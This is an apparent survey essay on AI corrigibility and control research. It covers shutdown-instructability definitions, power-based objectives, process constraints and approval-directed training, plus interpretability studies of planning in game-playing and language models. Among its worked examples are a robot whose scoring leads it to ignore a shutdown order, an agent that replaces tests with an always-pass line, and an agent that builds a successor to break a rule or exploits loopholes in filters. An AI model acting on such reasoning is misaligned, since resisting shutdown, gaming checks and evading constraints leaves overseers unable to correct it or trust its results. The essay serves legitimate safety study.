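Suppose the owner, by herself, has a 0.5 probability of posting a parcel and a 0.6 probability of fetching milk. A robot that takes her calls raises these to 0.95 and 0.9. A robot that insists on posting parcels also raises the first to 0.95, but if it has taken her only bicycle and won't bring it back, her probability of getting milk might fall from 0.6 to 0.4, which makes the robot obstructive. The robot can't meet the condition by making her less able to manage alone, because the comparison is with a world in which nobody turned it on. Persuading her to stop wanting milk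 doesn't help either, since the condition for that case still depends on whether she gets milk.

Non-obstruction sets a minimum, so a search gains nothing by going far beyond it, and Harms's minus sign has no counterpart here. But a robot that never leaves its dock also meets that minimum, and so does one that can't be stopped but reads its owner's mind and serves her perfectly whatever she values. Accepting correction is a good way to avoid obstructing someone whose goals the AI doesn't know, which is how Turner explains the appeal of corrigibility. An AI that knows those goals can avoid obstructing her without accepting correction.

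In 2023 Ryan Carey, whose game with the sign error appears above, and Tom Everitt formally defined a variant of corrigibility called shutdown instructability. It requires the AI to shut down when the overseer asks, and not to undermine her ability to ask when she should. A robot that always stops on request but hides the damage it is doing would fail, because the overseer wouldn't know to ask it to stop. Carey and Everitt prove that their condition protects the overseer from harm and preserves her autonomy.

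This definition directly addresses an AI that changes its overseer. But to use it in a plan evaluator, a designer would have to specify when the overseer ought to ask for a shutdown, which depends on what counts as harm to her. If the AI can alter the preferences that define harm, it can meet the condition by making her content with anything. The designer therefore has to define harm independently of what the AI could persuade the overseer to accept.

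In 2025, Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham returned to maximising human power, with an objective that covers many people at once. For each person, the AI considers a wide range of possible goals and estimates how likely the person would be to achieve each one, given the limits of their reasoning. It then combines these estimates across people and time in a way that favours reliable abilities and an even distribution of power. A formula could favour reliability by, for example, squaring each probability before adding them up. One goal that a person is certain to achieve would then count for 1, while two goals with a 50% chance each would count for 0.5 in total.

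The AI maximises this objective "softly", meaning it usually picks high-scoring actions but not always the highest-scoring one. This reduces the damage a flaw in the formula could do, but doesn't eliminate it. Heitzig and Potham worked out what the objective recommends in several simple situations and tested it in a small gridworld, where a robot learned to open a locked door for a person without knowing where she wanted to go. These tests show that the objective can produce helpful behaviour when the AI doesn't know the person's goal, but a gridworld offers few opportunities to manipulate anyone.

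Because the objective counts many possible goals, the AI gains little by changing which of them a person has, but it can gain by changing what she is able to do. Teaching her to read a map would raise the score and do no harm. Pushing her into training she doesn't want would also raise it, as would talking her out of a promise that narrows her options. A person often has good reasons to give up power, and an AI that scores only her power has no incentive to respect those reasons.

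Shutdown is a choice of this sort, since it takes away the AI's help. Suppose an owner has ten possible goals. One is for her robot to be off, and she could achieve five of the other nine without it. If the evaluator counts the goals she can achieve, obeying a shutdown order leaves her with six, while ignoring the order and helping with everything else leaves her with nine. A robot that maximises this count ignores the order. If she can restart the robot whenever she likes, obeying leaves her able to achieve all ten, so the robot shuts down. Under this simple count, whether the robot obeys depends on how easily she can turn it back on, and it would still have a reason to refuse a permanent shutdown.

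## Corrigibility as a constraint on process

With a process constraint, the owner could keep the parcel robot's original goal and forbid any plan that leaves the phone behind. Nobody would then have to calculate how much value to assign to her control over the robot.

### Removing plans before they are scored

The most direct constraint is a filter between the part of the search that proposes plans and the evaluator that scores them. Suppose the robot could leave the phone at home (scoring 0.95), carry it along the main road (0.855) or carry it through the park (0.84). The filter removes the plan without the phone, so the evaluator compares only the other two and picks the main road. Making the parcel more valuable can't lead the robot to leave the phone at home, because the evaluator never receives that plan.

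A designer could instead check the winning plan just before the robot carries it out, and have the search fall back on the next best plan if the check fails. The robot would behave the same way, but its search would already have calculated how much better it could do without the phone. Soares and colleagues considered it dangerous to run such a search at all, which is a reason to filter plans earlier.

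However, a filter applied before the world model makes its predictions has less information, because the plan is still only a list of steps. "Leave the phone on the hall table" is easy to recognise as forbidden, but "take the scenic route" may or may not involve twenty minutes without a signal. To classify that step, the filter has to predict whether a call would get through. A constraint on process can therefore depend on the world model almost as much as a target does.

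### Ranking obedience above the task

A designer can also keep every plan but rank obedience so far above the task that the task matters only when choosing between equally obedient plans. Nayebi's assistant works this way. Its five scores cover, in order of priority, deference to the human, access to the off switch, truthfulness, low side effects and the task itself.

Nayebi motivates the design with an impossibility result about agents that maximise a single stream of reward. In the environments he considers, a shutdown action earns nothing from then on, a tampering action replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice the highest ordinary reward, and some catastrophes earn a small positive reward by mistake. He argues that no reward function can meet all five of the 2015 conditions in every such environment.

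His own design still adds its five scores into one number, using weights α₁ to α₅. Large enough gaps between the weights make the sum behave like a strict ranking. Let the task be worth between −B and B, and let c be the size of the smallest side-effect penalty that can occur. The weights must fall from α₁ to α₅ and satisfy

- α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅
- α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅
- α₄ > (2B/c)α₅

If B is 1 and c is 0.1, weights of 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 are enough, because the task can never be worth more than B. But if c is 0.001, α₄ has to exceed 2,000, and the weights above it have to grow too. Nayebi suggests rounding penalties up to multiples of some fixed size, or ignoring side effects below a threshold. Rounding up makes the assistant treat a trivial side effect like a modest one, while a threshold lets it cause any amount of total harm through side effects that each fall below the threshold.

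Nayebi proves that an assistant can be corrigible and still harm people on average, or help them on average without being corrigible. His design benefits the human if she reliably switches the assistant off when she expects its action to do more harm than good, and if switching it off does no harm on average.

He also extends the one-round guarantee to many rounds, but only for an assistant that barely plans ahead. The proof requires the safety margins to exceed anything that later rounds could contribute to the total. Given the order of the weights, this is possible only if the discount factor γ, which measures how much a reward in the next round counts compared with one now, is below 1/9. A reward two rounds away then counts for less than 1/81 of an immediate one.

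The bound on failure also loosens quickly with more rounds. If γ is 0.1, the same amount of error gives a bound 11,111 times as large over five rounds as over one. The proof can't rule out misbehavior by a more patient assistant, though none of this means that one would misbehave.

### Judging steps by approval

Nayebi's assistant asks permission before it acts. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed using the overseer's opinion of an action as its score. In a 2017 post also called *Corrigibility*, he describes an approval-directed agent. It predicts what the overseer would say if asked how happy each possible action would make her, then takes the action with the best predicted answer.

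Suppose the parcel robot predicts that its owner would rate leaving the phone at home 2 out of 10 and carrying it 8. The robot carries the phone. Leaving it behind would make delivery more likely, but that matters only if it affects her rating. If she presses the off button, the robot stops because it predicts that she wants it to stop. It doesn't need a carefully balanced reward or uncertainty about her deeper values to do this.

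Christiano calls agents that follow the overseer's short-term preferences "act-based". He contrasts them with an agent that shares her long-term values and accepts correction only to serve those values. Even a slight difference between its values and hers could turn that agent against her, and he thinks assistance games have this problem.

An act-based agent can be wrong about its overseer's preferences too, but Christiano thinks the predictions that matter most are easy. An agent doesn't need a detailed model of human values to predict that people want a machine to stop when they press its off button, or that they don't want it to lie to them. He also argues that recognising whether a plan misleads someone is easier than inventing the plan, so an agent clever enough to deceive its overseer should be able to predict her objection. Yudkowsky has suggested that this seems easy only from a human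 point of view. Christiano disagrees, and expects more capable agents to make better predictions. But he limits the claim mostly to situations like those in training, and would look for exceptions by testing the predictor on inputs chosen to make it fail.

His argument is convincing when the overseer understands what she is judging. If the robot proposes "the short way" without mentioning that it goes through a tunnel, she might give it a 9. Her score then reflects only what she has noticed, and she may have missed something she would mind. Relying on her approval also limits what the agent can achieve, because she may reject a good step if she can't see its purpose.

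In 2025 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues applied a similar idea to training, in a method called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an early step for rewards that arrive later, so an agent can learn to set up a trick in one step that earns reward in another. MONA credits a step only for its immediate reward and the overseer's opinion of it. The overseer can consider the step's future effects when forming that opinion, but training doesn't pass later rewards back to the step.

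*Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025) mentions an example that the MONA paper explores. An agent earns points when its code passes a set of automatic tests, but it can also score highly by replacing the tests with a line that always reports success. Suppose it can replace the tests in one step and write the code in the next, and that its code would pass the real tests 60 per cent of the time. Ordinary training credits the replacement with raising the pass rate from 60 to 100 per cent. With MONA, the credit depends on how the overseer rates the new tests, and she will rate them poorly if she reads them.

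If the agent can replace the tests and submit the code in a single step, it gets the reward immediately, so MONA's short horizon doesn't prevent this. MONA constrains how training assigns credit but not how the trained network plans. The network may still learn to search ahead internally, because predicting what an overseer will approve of can take foresight.

### Rewriting a constraint as a penalty

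Forbidding disobedience may differ little in practice from giving it a bad score. Suppose an agent chooses the highest-scoring of three plans. X is worth 10 but breaks a rule, while Y is worth 6 and doesn't. Z is worth 9 because the agent builds a successor that breaks the rule on its behalf. Z is allowed, since the rule covers only what the agent does itself. The agent chooses Z if the design forbids X, and also if it lowers X's score by more than 1.

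| Plan | Value | Violations | Violations counted | Score with a penalty of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Y | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Z | 9 | 1 | 0 | 9 |

If only X and Y are available, a constraint selects Y, and so does any penalty above 4. If Z is also available, the constraint selects Z, and so does every penalty above 4, even one of a million. If the rule also counts the successor's violation, the constraint excludes Z and a penalty of 5 reduces Z's score to 4, so both select Y. The choice therefore depends on what the rule measures, whether the designer calls it a constraint or a target.

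Nayebi's design illustrates this as well. His assistant also maximises a single number, so splitting the score into five parts can't be how it avoids his impossibility result. It avoids the result because the number depends on different things. The agent in the impossibility result gains from tampering with its reward, while the assistant loses points for acting without permission and can be penalised for side effects that include changes to its own values.

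A large enough gain outweighs any finite penalty but not an absolute constraint. Neither applies to violations that the rule's definition leaves out.

### Whether mixed preferences last

A constraint might also disappear as an AI becomes more capable, leaving only its preferences about outcomes. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes calls preferences about the state of the world after a plan is finished "consequentialist". He expects superintelligent AI to have some, because the best way to accomplish something ambitious is to want it accomplished. But he thinks it could also have other preferences, such as for people to remain in control, and he answers three arguments that these would not last.

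Some argue that AIs that care only about outcomes will outcompete the rest. Byrnes expects a single AI to become powerful enough to prevent rivals from appearing, and thinks it could do this without caring only about outcomes. The mathematician John von Neumann didn't care only about outcomes, and Byrnes is confident that an AI comparable to a million very fast, telepathic copies of him could prevent rivals forever. This is a good answer if one AI gets far ahead. But if several AIs of similar ability compete for years, one that has to keep its overseer in control may still lose to one that doesn't.

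Another argument is that when an AI reflects on its preferences, those about outcomes will crowd out the others. Byrnes thinks this is probably wrong, or at least overstated, though he is less certain. He objects to treating "optimization pressure" as a force acting on the AI from outside. He thinks a superintelligent AI will optimise what it wants to optimise, using methods it wants to use. He also thinks it is a mistake to picture the other preferences as rules the AI follows grudgingly while looking for loopholes. Someone who sincerely wants to be a good friend, for example, may put all their intelligence and creativity into being one.

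Byrnes takes more seriously the argument that training selects for high reward and that, in the limit, the system with the highest reward may be one that pursues reward by any means available. He thinks this is a real danger for the brain-like AI he expects, because the usual reward functions are what he calls "behaviorist". They depend on what an AI visibly does and not on what it is thinking, so punishing it for lying is the same as punishing it for getting caught. He believes the human brain uses a different kind of reward to produce compassion and respect for norms, so a solution probably exists, but nobody has worked it out yet.

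He is less worried about the language models of 2025, because he thinks most of their abilities come from imitating human text. But he expects the danger to grow as developers rely more on rewarding success at tasks. Training that grades only results creates the same problem for constraints as for history targets.

One commenter argued that an AI with mixed preferences needs some way of trading them off, and that any consistent tradeoff can be written as a single utility function. A designer who leaves the tradeoff vague can imagine a different one in each case, and so wrongly believe that a proposal works. She also can't simply switch the AI between two utility functions, because that brings back the problem with the shutdown button.

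Byrnes agreed but replied, in line with Shah's construction, that this alone implies nothing about behaviour. As in 2021, he had no specific function to offer. The commenter was right to ask for one, because the tradeoff determines which plan a plan evaluator selects. The commenter also suspected that a function with the properties Byrnes wanted would be too complex for training to find.

### Successors and loopholes

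A commenter named Jeremy made a narrower objection, which is essentially the case of plan Z. An AI that objects to committing murder itself won't necessarily build a successor with the same objection, whereas one that wants more people to live will want its successors to want this too. He compared the AI's objection to disgust at picking up insects. Someone who feels this disgust may be happy to let somebody else pick them up, and may even want to lose the feeling if it gets in the way. Modifying oneself is a lot like building a successor, so an AI could also drop its own constraint.

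Byrnes replied that a preference for the world to keep some property doesn't depend on who is acting, so it carries over to successors. He also suggested that people's notion of responsibility covers what they build, so if you make a robot that murders your friend, you have been a bad friend even though you didn't kill them yourself. He wasn't sure this notion would hold up under closer philosophical examination. Jeremy agreed that preferences about the world carry over well, but still called them consequentialist. He thought the versions with the fewest loopholes looked more like goals about consequences than rules about actions.

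Jeremy's point is strong against constraints that cover only the agent's own acts. A constraint that also covers successors has to track what happens after the agent acts, which makes it much like a history target.

In Nayebi's model, any successor an agent launches has the same scores and weights by definition. A real assistant might create an agent in other ways, such as writing a program and asking someone else to run it, so a designer might want to check each new program for obedience. But Nayebi proves that no algorithm can determine, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. Such an algorithm would also solve the halting problem, the provably unsolvable problem of determining whether any given program eventually stops.

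This doesn't rule out proving that a particular simple helper is safe, and Nayebi shows that checking a helper over a limited number of steps is feasible. But a helper that passes a check covering 1,000 steps could still disobey at step 1,001.

Christiano answers that a corrigible agent will want its successors to share the overseer's preferences, not its own. The agent may be slightly wrong about what she wants, but it knows she would prefer its successors to understand her better, so he expects mistakes to shrink from one generation to the next. He compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than a balance beam, where any slip is a fall. He concedes that some small changes to an agent could still push it out of the ravine. The agent also has to understand that the overseer's preferences cover what it builds, so this answer works best if it pursues corrigibility rather than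 just following a list of forbidden acts.

Jeremy argued that even an agent that sincerely cares about a constraint, but also has other goals, will look for ways to satisfy all of them at once. An observer might call these loopholes, while the agent would just see them as clever plans.

A more capable search also finds more forbidden plans that the filter misses. Suppose the filter lets through one forbidden plan in 1,000, and any that gets through scores higher than all the permitted plans. If the mistakes are independent, a search that generates ten forbidden plans has about a 1 per cent chance of choosing one, while a search that generates 10,000 is almost certain to. The filter is equally accurate in both cases, so a constraint that works well on a weak planner may fail on a stronger one.

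Another commenter, Ryan, thought this misrepresented the constraints people actually want. Suppose a developer asks an AI with integrity to build a successor that also has integrity, to extend the idea sensibly to new situations, and to say so if it isn't going to try hard. Ryan expected the AI either to try honestly or to admit that it wouldn't. Such an AI wouldn't want to look for loopholes. He also found it bizarre to endorse a norm on reflection but not pass it on to a successor, since your future self is a kind of successor too.

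Jeremy accepted that this would work for an AI that already had a true, if approximate, commitment to what its instructor wanted. But he thought nobody knew how to build that commitment so that it would survive as the AI learned, became more intelligent and gained new options. Ryan answered that developers could test for it. If the tests went well and the AI wasn't faking good behaviour to protect other goals, he thought it probably had roughly the right properties, though he still thought the chance of catastrophe was substantial.

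They disagree less than it first appears, because both accept that a deep enough commitment to the overseer would close many of the loopholes. The parcel robot wouldn't send a helper without a phone if it cared whether its overseer could reach whoever had the parcel. Whether training can produce such a commitment, and whether tests can distinguish it from a good imitation, are empirical questions that a debate about constraints can't settle.

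### Borrowing the limits on subgoals

John Wentworth, who proposed retargeting a network's search, and David Lorell have suggested that planners may already contain a useful kind of constraint. A planner that divides a job into subgoals has to pursue each one without ruining the others. If the parcel robot needs a stamp, it shouldn't spend its bus fare on one or lose the parcel while it queues, because either would stop it from posting the parcel. It will also stop looking for a stamp, without resistance, if it learns that the postage is already paid. On this view, a corrigible AI would treat all its goals the way an ordinary planner treats its subgoals.

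The robot could protect its other subgoals by checking each plan against its final goal, but this takes a lot of computation when it has many subgoals. Ten subgoals with five possible plans each give nearly ten million combinations. If the robot only considers plans with local, reversible effects, it can check the 50 plans separately and be fairly confident that they won't interfere with each other. If the same limits are useful for almost any final goal, a designer could build them in without knowing what the final goal will be.

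One commenter on the proposal suggested treating these limits as prices. The planner would charge each subgoal for the materials, time and space it uses, and for side effects such as pollution. This resembles the result in economics that, under certain conditions, an efficient allocation of resources corresponds to a set of prices. It is also close to the equivalence between constraints and penalties, and it has the same weakness, because the planner has to notice an effect before it can charge for it. Another participant thought this would be especially difficult for effects on people, who respond to an AI in complex ways.

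The same participant worried that strict limits would paralyse an agent, while looser ones would let it find a way around them. An agent could avoid both problems by asking its overseer whenever a step seemed less reversible than usual, but the proposal doesn't necessarily include an overseer. The reply was that strict limits only illustrated the idea, and that the common pattern behind them was what mattered.

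A larger difficulty is that a subgoal only has to respect what the final goal needs. The robot keeps its bus fare because it has to catch the bus, but it has no such reason to keep the phone its overseer could use to recall it, since a recall would stop it from posting the parcel. The limits that are useful for almost any final goal might therefore protect money, tools and unbroken parcels, but not the overseer's ability to interrupt. To protect that too, the designer has to make the robot treat its errand as one part of whatever she is trying to do, which is close to what Harms wants from a corrigible AI.

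### Doing without long-term goals

Loopholes are most dangerous when an AI has a lot to gain from them. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that developers should mostly avoid giving AIs long-term goals about outcomes. He is responding to Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect training to give AIs strange, inhuman drives. They think a superintelligence with such drives would take over and create a world people would find worthless. Carlsmith accepts that slightly wrong long-term goals could lead to this outcome if an AI optimised for them hard enough. He concludes that developers should aim for AIs that follow instructions safely.

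Carlsmith thinks such an AI is safe mainly because it is motivated to reject "rogue" options, such as seizing power. This motivation applies to actions, not distant results. It needn't resemble a human's, as long as it rules out the dangerous options the AI actually encounters. A parcel robot that always carried its phone because of an odd attachment to flat rectangular objects would be safe enough on its errand, but might no longer be if its owner replaced the phone with a round pager. Carlsmith compares this with image classifiers, which make some mistakes that no person would make but can still be reliable enough to use, even on pictures unlike their training data.

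The comparison is less reassuring for a system with an internal search. A classifier usually receives photographs that nobody chose to fool it, but a planner generates the plans that its own constraint has to judge and keeps the best of those that pass. This makes the constraint's mistakes more likely to matter, much as a classifier's would if someone were looking for photographs it gets wrong. Carlsmith acknowledges a version of this problem, in which an AI with some long-term goals might choose the "nearest unblocked strategy", a harmful plan that its other motivations happen to allow.

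Keeping goals short-term reduces this danger. A robot that cares only about today's parcel gains little from a loophole that would give it control of the post office for years. But Carlsmith makes an exception for long-term goals that follow from safe instructions, and this exception could be large. If an owner asks an AI to run her business for ten years, the AI has a ten-year goal and reasons to avoid being switched off before then. Its refusal to go rogue has to hold for all ten years. Carlsmith thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with alien drives to reject power over people. If developers have to rely on this with early systems, he wants them to move quickly to a different arrangement.

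## What trained planners have been found to aim at

If a trained network plans, training rather than a programmer has produced whatever its plans aim at, so researchers have to look for it among millions of numbers. They mostly use probes and interventions. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a fact, such as the move a network will make after its next one, from the network's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes an input. An intervention changes some activations to see whether the behaviour changes to match.

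A probe that predicts a model's future outputs is weak evidence of planning by itself. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) gives the example of a model that only ever outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future outputs, but counting in twos takes no planning.

### A piece of cheese

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network with 3.5 million parameters that walks through mazes to find cheese. In training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right. When it was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes went to the top-right corner instead. Training had never distinguished between the two goals, and the network had learned both.

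Mini and colleagues used three distances in the maze to predict whether the network would reach the cheese. They were right 82.4 per cent of the time, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing that it would. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after they allowed for the number of steps needed to reach it, which suggests that nearby cheese attracts the network even when the route is long.

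A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations that roughly maps onto the maze. Eleven of them track the cheese. Mini and colleagues replaced the activations in these eleven with those from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the network's preferred move at the point where the routes divide changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place, the move changed in 11 per cent.

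The researchers then set a single activation, out of 32,768, to a large positive value. The network often walked to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese, though this worked less well for places far from the path to the top-right corner. They measured the effect as the geometric mean of the probabilities the network gave to each correct step towards the chosen square. In 13 × 13 mazes this averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. A network that took each correct step with probability 0.647 would complete a ten-step path without a mistake about 1 per cent of the time, though it could make a mistake and still arrive. Moving the real cheese worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must track the cheese too.

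The edit changes where the network registers the cheese. This is like moving the post office on the parcel robot's map. The robot would walk to a different building, but it would still be trying to post a parcel. Wentworth's proposal to retarget a search would require giving the robot a different errand. Another of Mini and colleagues' interventions comes closer to this. They calculated how the activations change when the top-right corner is moved further up, and adding this difference made the network more likely to go to the corner. But subtracting it didn't make the network less likely to go there, so the difference can't be used to both strengthen and weaken the network's pursuit of the corner. Both goals are also places, and the network had learned both before the edits.

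### Routes for boxes

The maze results don't show that the network compares plans. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for planning in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle where the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 grid. A box pushed into the wrong corner can't be moved out, so it helps to think ahead. The designers gave the network no explicit world model.

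Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player would later step onto it, if at all, and the direction in which the player would push a box off it, if at all. The probes did far better with the network's activations than with the raw board. Their predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. These routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. When an obvious route was blocked, the network dropped it and found a longer one. When the researchers made the player stand still for the first five steps, the plans improved during the wait.

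To check that the network uses these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They edited the network's activations to mark the short route as one the player would never take and to add an arrow at the start of the long one. Edits to the player's path made the network take the long route in 90 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the layer, compared with about 28 to 34 per cent for random edits of a similar size. Edits to a box's path succeeded in 56 to 81 per cent of cases, compared with 4 to 32 per cent for random edits.

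*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) partly explains how a network trained to play Sokoban plans its moves. The network stores planned moves in particular channels, and the connections between these channels encode how each move changes a position, which gives the network part of a world model. The connections extend a route from both ends. An obstacle puts negative values into the channels. These values spread back along the route and erase its last few steps, so another route can replace it.

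This is close to the parcel robot's search, with proposals, predictions and a way of rejecting bad plans. But the targets are squares marked on the board, and Bush and colleagues' edits changed the network's route to them, not its aim of covering them. That aim may be part of the connections that start routes from the target squares, rather than stored separately. If so, an engineer would have to change how the network searches in order to change what it searches for.

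### Moves on a chessboard

Chess, unlike Sokoban, requires a player to allow for an opponent's replies. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, an engine that normally combines a neural network with a search procedure written by programmers. The researchers used the network without the search procedure. In this setup, it chooses each move in one pass and still has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

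The researchers collected about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker version of it didn't. In each one, Leela makes a move, the opponent replies, and Leela moves again. The researchers replaced the activations on one square at a time with those from a slightly altered position. In the tenth layer, replacing the activations on the square where Leela's second move would land reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. The most sensitive of the other squares, excluding the one changed in the altered position and the one where the first move lands, gave an average reduction of 0.55, enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 37 per cent.

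Jenner and colleagues also found a connection that carries information from the later move's landing square back to the first move's. The connection is one number among about 1.5 million of its type, and setting it to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe could predict the later move with 92 per cent accuracy. The opponent's reply mattered less, perhaps because it was usually obvious in these puzzles.

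Their tests covered only one line of play at a time, so they couldn't show whether Leela compares alternatives. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports evidence that Leela considers several lines and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How far ahead it looks depends heavily on the position.

Look-ahead doesn't always decide the move, though. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela would choose if it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles where it found the right move partway through and then chose a different one. Almost half of these solutions end in checkmate. Look-ahead was still working in these puzzles, but the late layers favoured cautious moves, such as ones that protect Leela's own king. When the researchers steered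 the network away from caution, it solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles it had got wrong. With the same steering on a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it gained 519 correct solutions and lost 129.

Leela has a separate output that estimates who will win. In 97 per cent of the puzzles where Leela dropped the right move, this output rated the position after the right move higher than the position after the move Leela chose, but Leela's habits still determined the move. An engineer could therefore put a good target in a planner's evaluator and find that the planner still followed its old habits.

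A learned habit can override a winning plan, which also offers some encouragement to anyone who hopes to train an AI to stop when told. But Leela's cautious habit was easy to weaken. Sandmann and colleagues found that Leela does solve these puzzles when its outside search runs long enough, although the habit makes the search need more computation. If an AI's obedience were a habit like this, giving it more time to search might weaken that too.

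### Words not yet written

Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how one of its Claude models writes rhyming couplets. They found that the model represents possible rhymes before it starts the second line. When they replaced the planned word with another, the model often wrote a line that led up to the new word. *ParaScopes* (2025) says this kind of tracing has provided some of the strongest evidence of planning in neural networks.

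*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* sets a stricter test for planning than finding a future word in the activations. The model must represent a planned word or concept, and that representation must cause it both to produce the word later and to write something beforehand that makes the word fit. For example, a model that is going to write "accountant" has to write "an" before it. If the model writes "an" for some other reason and only then selects "accountant", it hasn't planned in this sense.

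*Where's the Plan?* (2026) likewise distinguishes representations that a probe can detect from those the model uses. It cites steering experiments that place the planning site at the last word token in most open-source models with up to 30 billion parameters. An engineer who wanted to replace a planned word would need to know which representation the model uses, because editing one it doesn't use would have no effect.

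A language model's goal can also be more abstract than a word. According to *ParaScopes*, work by Marks and colleagues on hidden goals shows that models can represent goal states that guide what they write. "The owner can still call me back" could in principle be such a state.

| Network | What its plans aim at | What researchers replaced | Counterfactual or relational content |
|---|---|---|---|
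| Maze solver | A location | The location, in part | None shown |
| Sokoban players | Target squares, reached by planned moves | The route | Alternative routes |
| Leela | Moves in a winning line | Information about a planned move | Alternative lines, and some sign of the opponent's replies |
| Language models writing couplets | A word | The word | None shown |

The alternative routes and lines are counterfactual only in that they concern what would happen if the network acted differently. A corrigible robot also has to represent what it would do if its owner acted differently. None of these experiments found such a representation, but the networks had little reason to learn one, because the mazes and puzzles contained no overseer and nobody rewarded the networks for staying open to correction. The results are therefore weak evidence about what training with an overseer would produce. Language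 models were also trained on a lot of text about people giving orders and changing their minds, so they may well have the concept of corrigibility even if they don't use it to score plans.

### Whether there is a search to retarget

Wentworth's proposal also requires a search that would work just as well with another goal. Rohin Shah doubted that trained systems would contain one. He regarded the idea that they would as a very specific claim about how intelligence works, supported only by weak arguments. He also argued that a trained network could compare only a few plans, so most of its intelligence would go into generating them.

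Another participant agreed but thought selecting among plans could still help a lot. Once a system generates reasonable plans, comparing a hundred times as many can considerably improve the best one, as long as the system can tell good plans from bad ones in advance. For example, if plan quality follows a bell curve, the best of 100 plans is on average about 2.5 standard deviations better than a typical one. The participant also thought general planning was useful for unfamiliar problems, which require deliberate experiments because there are few past examples to copy.

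Shah described two designs that Wentworth might have in mind. One is a system that is nothing but a single search for a fixed goal. Because it never has to pursue another goal, training could fill it with shortcuts that work only for that one. The other is a system that contains a search subroutine and keeps giving it new problems. This subroutine can serve many goals, but the rest of the system decides which. Shah asked whether Wentworth wanted to replace that deciding part with a fixed concept. If so, and if this didn't cripple the system, he asked why training hadn't already done the same with a fixed concept of reward.

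Wentworth had the subroutine in mind, with the engineer retargeting only the outermost search. His evidence was that people already work like this. A colleague's job had included building a prototype of an office, finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas, and the colleague could take on each task without having their mind rebuilt. Shah expected that even someone with perfect tools for reading and editing a brain couldn't easily retarget an adult human. Wentworth thought they could, but that the result would be quite unlike a normal person, because it would pursue a single goal relentlessly, while most people act out of habit most of the time.

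By the end, Shah accepted that a trained system could plausibly have this design. He still expected real systems to be more specialised, with search playing a smaller part.

The game-playing networks give some support to both Wentworth and Shah. Bush and colleagues found the Sokoban network planning in levels with more boxes and targets than it had trained on, so its search isn't just a list of memorised solutions. But the search that Taufeeque and colleagues describe depends on the geometry of pushing boxes, and nobody could retarget it to a different task, such as delivering a parcel. Leela is closer to Shah's picture, because its look-ahead competes with habits learned from ordinary games. Both networks trained on only one game, though, so they didn't need a search that works for many goals. Such a search would be more useful to a system that does many kinds of work, which makes that system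 a better place to look for what Wentworth describes.

Shah also preferred methods that are still useful when interpretability tools are poor. In debate, two AIs argue in front of a human judge, and one might show that the other is thinking about making pathogens, even if nobody understands the rest of the other's network. Retargeting can't use such partial knowledge. The maze network shows the difficulty on a small scale, because Mini and colleagues found eleven channels that track the cheese and had evidence of other mechanisms they hadn't identified. An engineer who installed corrigibility in the parcel robot but missed some of the mechanisms behind its old goal might leave part of it still trying to post the parcel regardless of the consequences.

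### Matching plans to a learned concept

In Byrnes's 2021 proposal, the planner scores each plan by how well it matches a concept the AI has learned, "the humans will remain in control". The AI could learn this concept as people do, from books and videos, so nobody would have to write a formula for it. This is an advantage over Harms's measure of power, in which a minus sign rewarded ruining the world.

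Byrnes saw that such a concept may fail in strange situations. He suggested that the AI could notice when the associations that make up the concept conflict, and might then lower the plan's score or ask a person. He also wasn't sure that "remain in control" was the right concept, and considered adding others, such as "I'm behaving in a way that my programmers intended".

A commenter thought the difficulty would return in another form. If an AI has to satisfy something that recognises corrigible plans, then fooling the recogniser becomes part of making a plan that works. A program that plays board games can't make an illegal move because its programmers built the rules into the list of available moves. Nobody can list corrigible actions in advance like this, and the commenter expected the requirement that plans be corrigible to become more complicated as the AI's plans did.

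Alex Turner made a broader version of this objection in 2022, when he argued against building agents that aim for high evaluations of their plans. He compared two children whose mother wants them to work hard. One comes to care about working hard, while the other comes to care about finding plans that his model of his mother would rate highly. If that model gives a bizarre plan an enormous rating, the second child wants to carry it out, even if it involves no work. A more intelligent child would find more of these plans. The evaluator would therefore have to be reliable for every plan the agent could think of, and Turner thought designers could not come close to achieving this. He preferred agents whose values affect which plans they consider, so that they have no reason to look for mistakes in their own judgement.

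Byrnes had already answered the commenter with a similar distinction. He described Sally, a woman who wants to save the rainforest. Her concept of saving it is in her own head, but she judges a plan by what she thinks it will do. She would refuse a machine that would make her falsely believe she had saved the rainforest, because she can see that the trees would still be cut down. For the same reason, a planner that wants humans to remain in control wouldn't choose to tamper with its own concept of control if it predicts that people would lose control as a result.

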